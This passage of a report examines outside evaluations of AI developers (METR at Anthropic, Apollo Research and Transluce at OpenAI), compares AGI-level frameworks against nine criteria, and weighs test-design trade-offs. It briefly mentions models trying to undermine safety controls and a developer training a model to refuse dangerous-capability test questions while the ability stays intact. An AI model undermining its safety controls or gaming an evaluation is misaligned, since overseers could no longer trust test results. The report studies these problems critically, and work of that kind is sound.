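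When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the full report. White (2026), replying for the company on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Outsiders therefore have a second opinion from an organisation that Anthropic did not pay for the work, but they cannot check it themselves.

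OpenAI named four evaluators on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The programme has narrower access:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up AI research | OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls |
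| Length | Eleven weeks for the first report | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A few models, selected tests and records | Six staff, with limited access |
| Main limit | Anthropic can require some redactions | No published results on internal-only models | OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also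 has the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics thought these terms fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees. By early December, Nightingale researchers were warning that the limits might prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

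The companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since an evaluator could carry valuable research ideas to a competitor. But a person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that information about a model's risks can overlap with trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that publishes unwelcome findings may not be invited back, even if it takes no money.

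None of these arrangements amounts to certification. METR gave an opinion on Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic still decided whether the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI's programme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not which level a model reaches under the Preparedness Framework.

Besides better access, a certifier of AI levels would need a decision rule before starting work, just as an accountant needs rules that define profit before checking a company's profits. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk about "auditing" when companies do not make standardised claims about risk and researchers have no settled way to measure it.

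### The frameworks compared

This table applies the nine criteria to five frameworks, using the trigger versions for the capability thresholds:

| Criterion | Levels of AGI | OpenAI's five levels | Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds | A Definition of AGI | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Construct and use | Partly met: clear idea, but too many uses | Unmet: five kinds of property | Met: each covers a hazard and triggers safeguards | Met: ten named abilities | Met: 18 described scales for explaining and predicting results |
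| 2. Rules fixed in advance | Unmet: no task list, and "most" is undefined | Unmet: no tests | Partly met: some cut-offs, but no final rule | Partly met: fixed weights, but discretion in adapting tests | Met: published scales and a 50% rule |
| 3. Order | Partly met: upper levels are nested if the tasks stay the same | Unmet: systems can skip levels | Unmet, but a single threshold does not need it | Partly met: the order depends on the weights | Partly met: too few very hard questions |
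| 4. Rater agreement | Unmet: few independent ratings | Unmet: no rule to apply | Partly met: some outside reviews, with disputed evidence | Partly met: standard tests, adapted by one group | Partly met: good agreement, but among its authors |
| 5. Human baseline | Partly met: skilled adults, applied inconsistently | Unmet: no measured group | Partly met: some trials with and without the model | Partly met: defined group, but adapted tests | Partly met: a rule of thumb about groups of people |
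| 6. Uncertainty | Unmet: placements are only "approximate" | Unmet: no ranges | Partly met: "cannot rule out" can trigger safeguards | Unmet: a single percentage | Partly met: gives probabilities, but is weak at the top |
| 7. Prediction | Unmet: no benchmark to check | Unmet: no scores to check | Partly met: real attacks in cybersecurity, ambiguous trials in biology | Unmet: no check against real work | Partly met: predicts new test questions, not long jobs |
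| 8. Certification | Unmet: no certifier | Unmet: OpenAI decides | Partly met: outsiders review, but developers decide | Partly met: the framework's authors scored the models | Partly met: the framework's authors scored the models |
| 9. Revision | Partly met: public changes, but no procedure | Unmet: no rules | Partly met: published changes, but old and new levels can differ in meaning | Partly met: fixed abilities, but adjustable scoring | Partly met: new top levels would leave lower ones alone |

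These marks are judgements too, and a second rater might give some different ones. Adding them up would be a mistake, because the importance of each criterion depends on the use. A company choosing software should care most about prediction, while a regulator deciding whether to accept a developer's safety claim should care more about certification.

ADeLe comes closest to a measurement, but it would need pass marks and tests of real tasks before it could serve as a trigger. The thresholds set out what a developer will do, but often leave it unclear exactly when. Google DeepMind's newer cognitive framework would do well on several criteria if the company carried out its plan for private tasks, independent checks and a large human sample. The OECD has no models to sell, but its ratings still rest largely on expert judgement.

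### Trade-offs in designing the tests

Some of the criteria conflict in practice. If a developer publishes its test questions, models may be trained on them, but if it keeps them secret, outsiders cannot judge their quality. An independent body could inspect the secret questions and publish a random sample. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. Once the questions are retired and released, anyone can use the code to confirm that they are the originals.

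Publishing a sample also makes it possible to detect contamination. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 200 public questions but only 75% of 200 secret ones. The 15-point gap (95% confidence interval about 8 to 22) is too large to attribute to chance. If the questions were divided at random, the model has probably benefited from seeing the public ones.

A fixed test makes it easy to compare models over time, but only until they saturate it and it needs replacing. When the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles introduced a harder version, they announced and explained the change, but Aguilera Briones points out that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. To link scores across versions, a testing body could reuse some old questions, as exam boards do, and run several older models on both the old and new tests. It would need continued access to those models, which developers often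 withdraw.

Publishing a pass mark stops a developer from moving the cut-off afterwards, but it also gives the developer a target to train for. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that training a model to improve its score on a poor measure can become "teaching to the test", with no improvement in the ability itself. When the threshold marks a dangerous ability, the temptation is to lower the score instead. A developer might train a model to refuse the kinds of question on the test while leaving the dangerous ability intact.

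The best compromise is to publish the pass mark, the decision rule and the types of task, but keep most of the questions secret. The developer would then know what the model must or must not be able to do, but not which questions will decide the result. For a danger threshold, evaluators should also test a version of the model without refusal training, as Anthropic does.
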